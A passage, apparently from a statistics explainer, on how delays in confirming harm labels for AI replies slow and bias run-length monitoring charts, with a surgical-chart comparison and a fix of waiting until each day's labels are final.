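The run lengths also count replies, not days, and a label can arrive long after its reply. Gomon and colleagues point out that surgical charts based on survival to a fixed day have the same delay, because nobody can record a patient as a survivor until that day has passed. If a company grades 10,000 replies a day and its reviewers take a week to confirm the labels, the 26,000 replies of the second case arrive in under three days, but the alarm comes after almost ten days.

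Uneven delays are worse. An automatic grader might clear safe replies at once, while suspected harmful ones wait a week for a person to read them. When a surge of high-risk requests ends, E falls immediately, but reviewers keep confirming harmful outputs from the surge for another week. During that week, the adjusted chart drifts upward as the unadjusted one does in the first case. To prevent this, the company can leave each day's requests out of the chart until every label for that day is final, then add their weights together.
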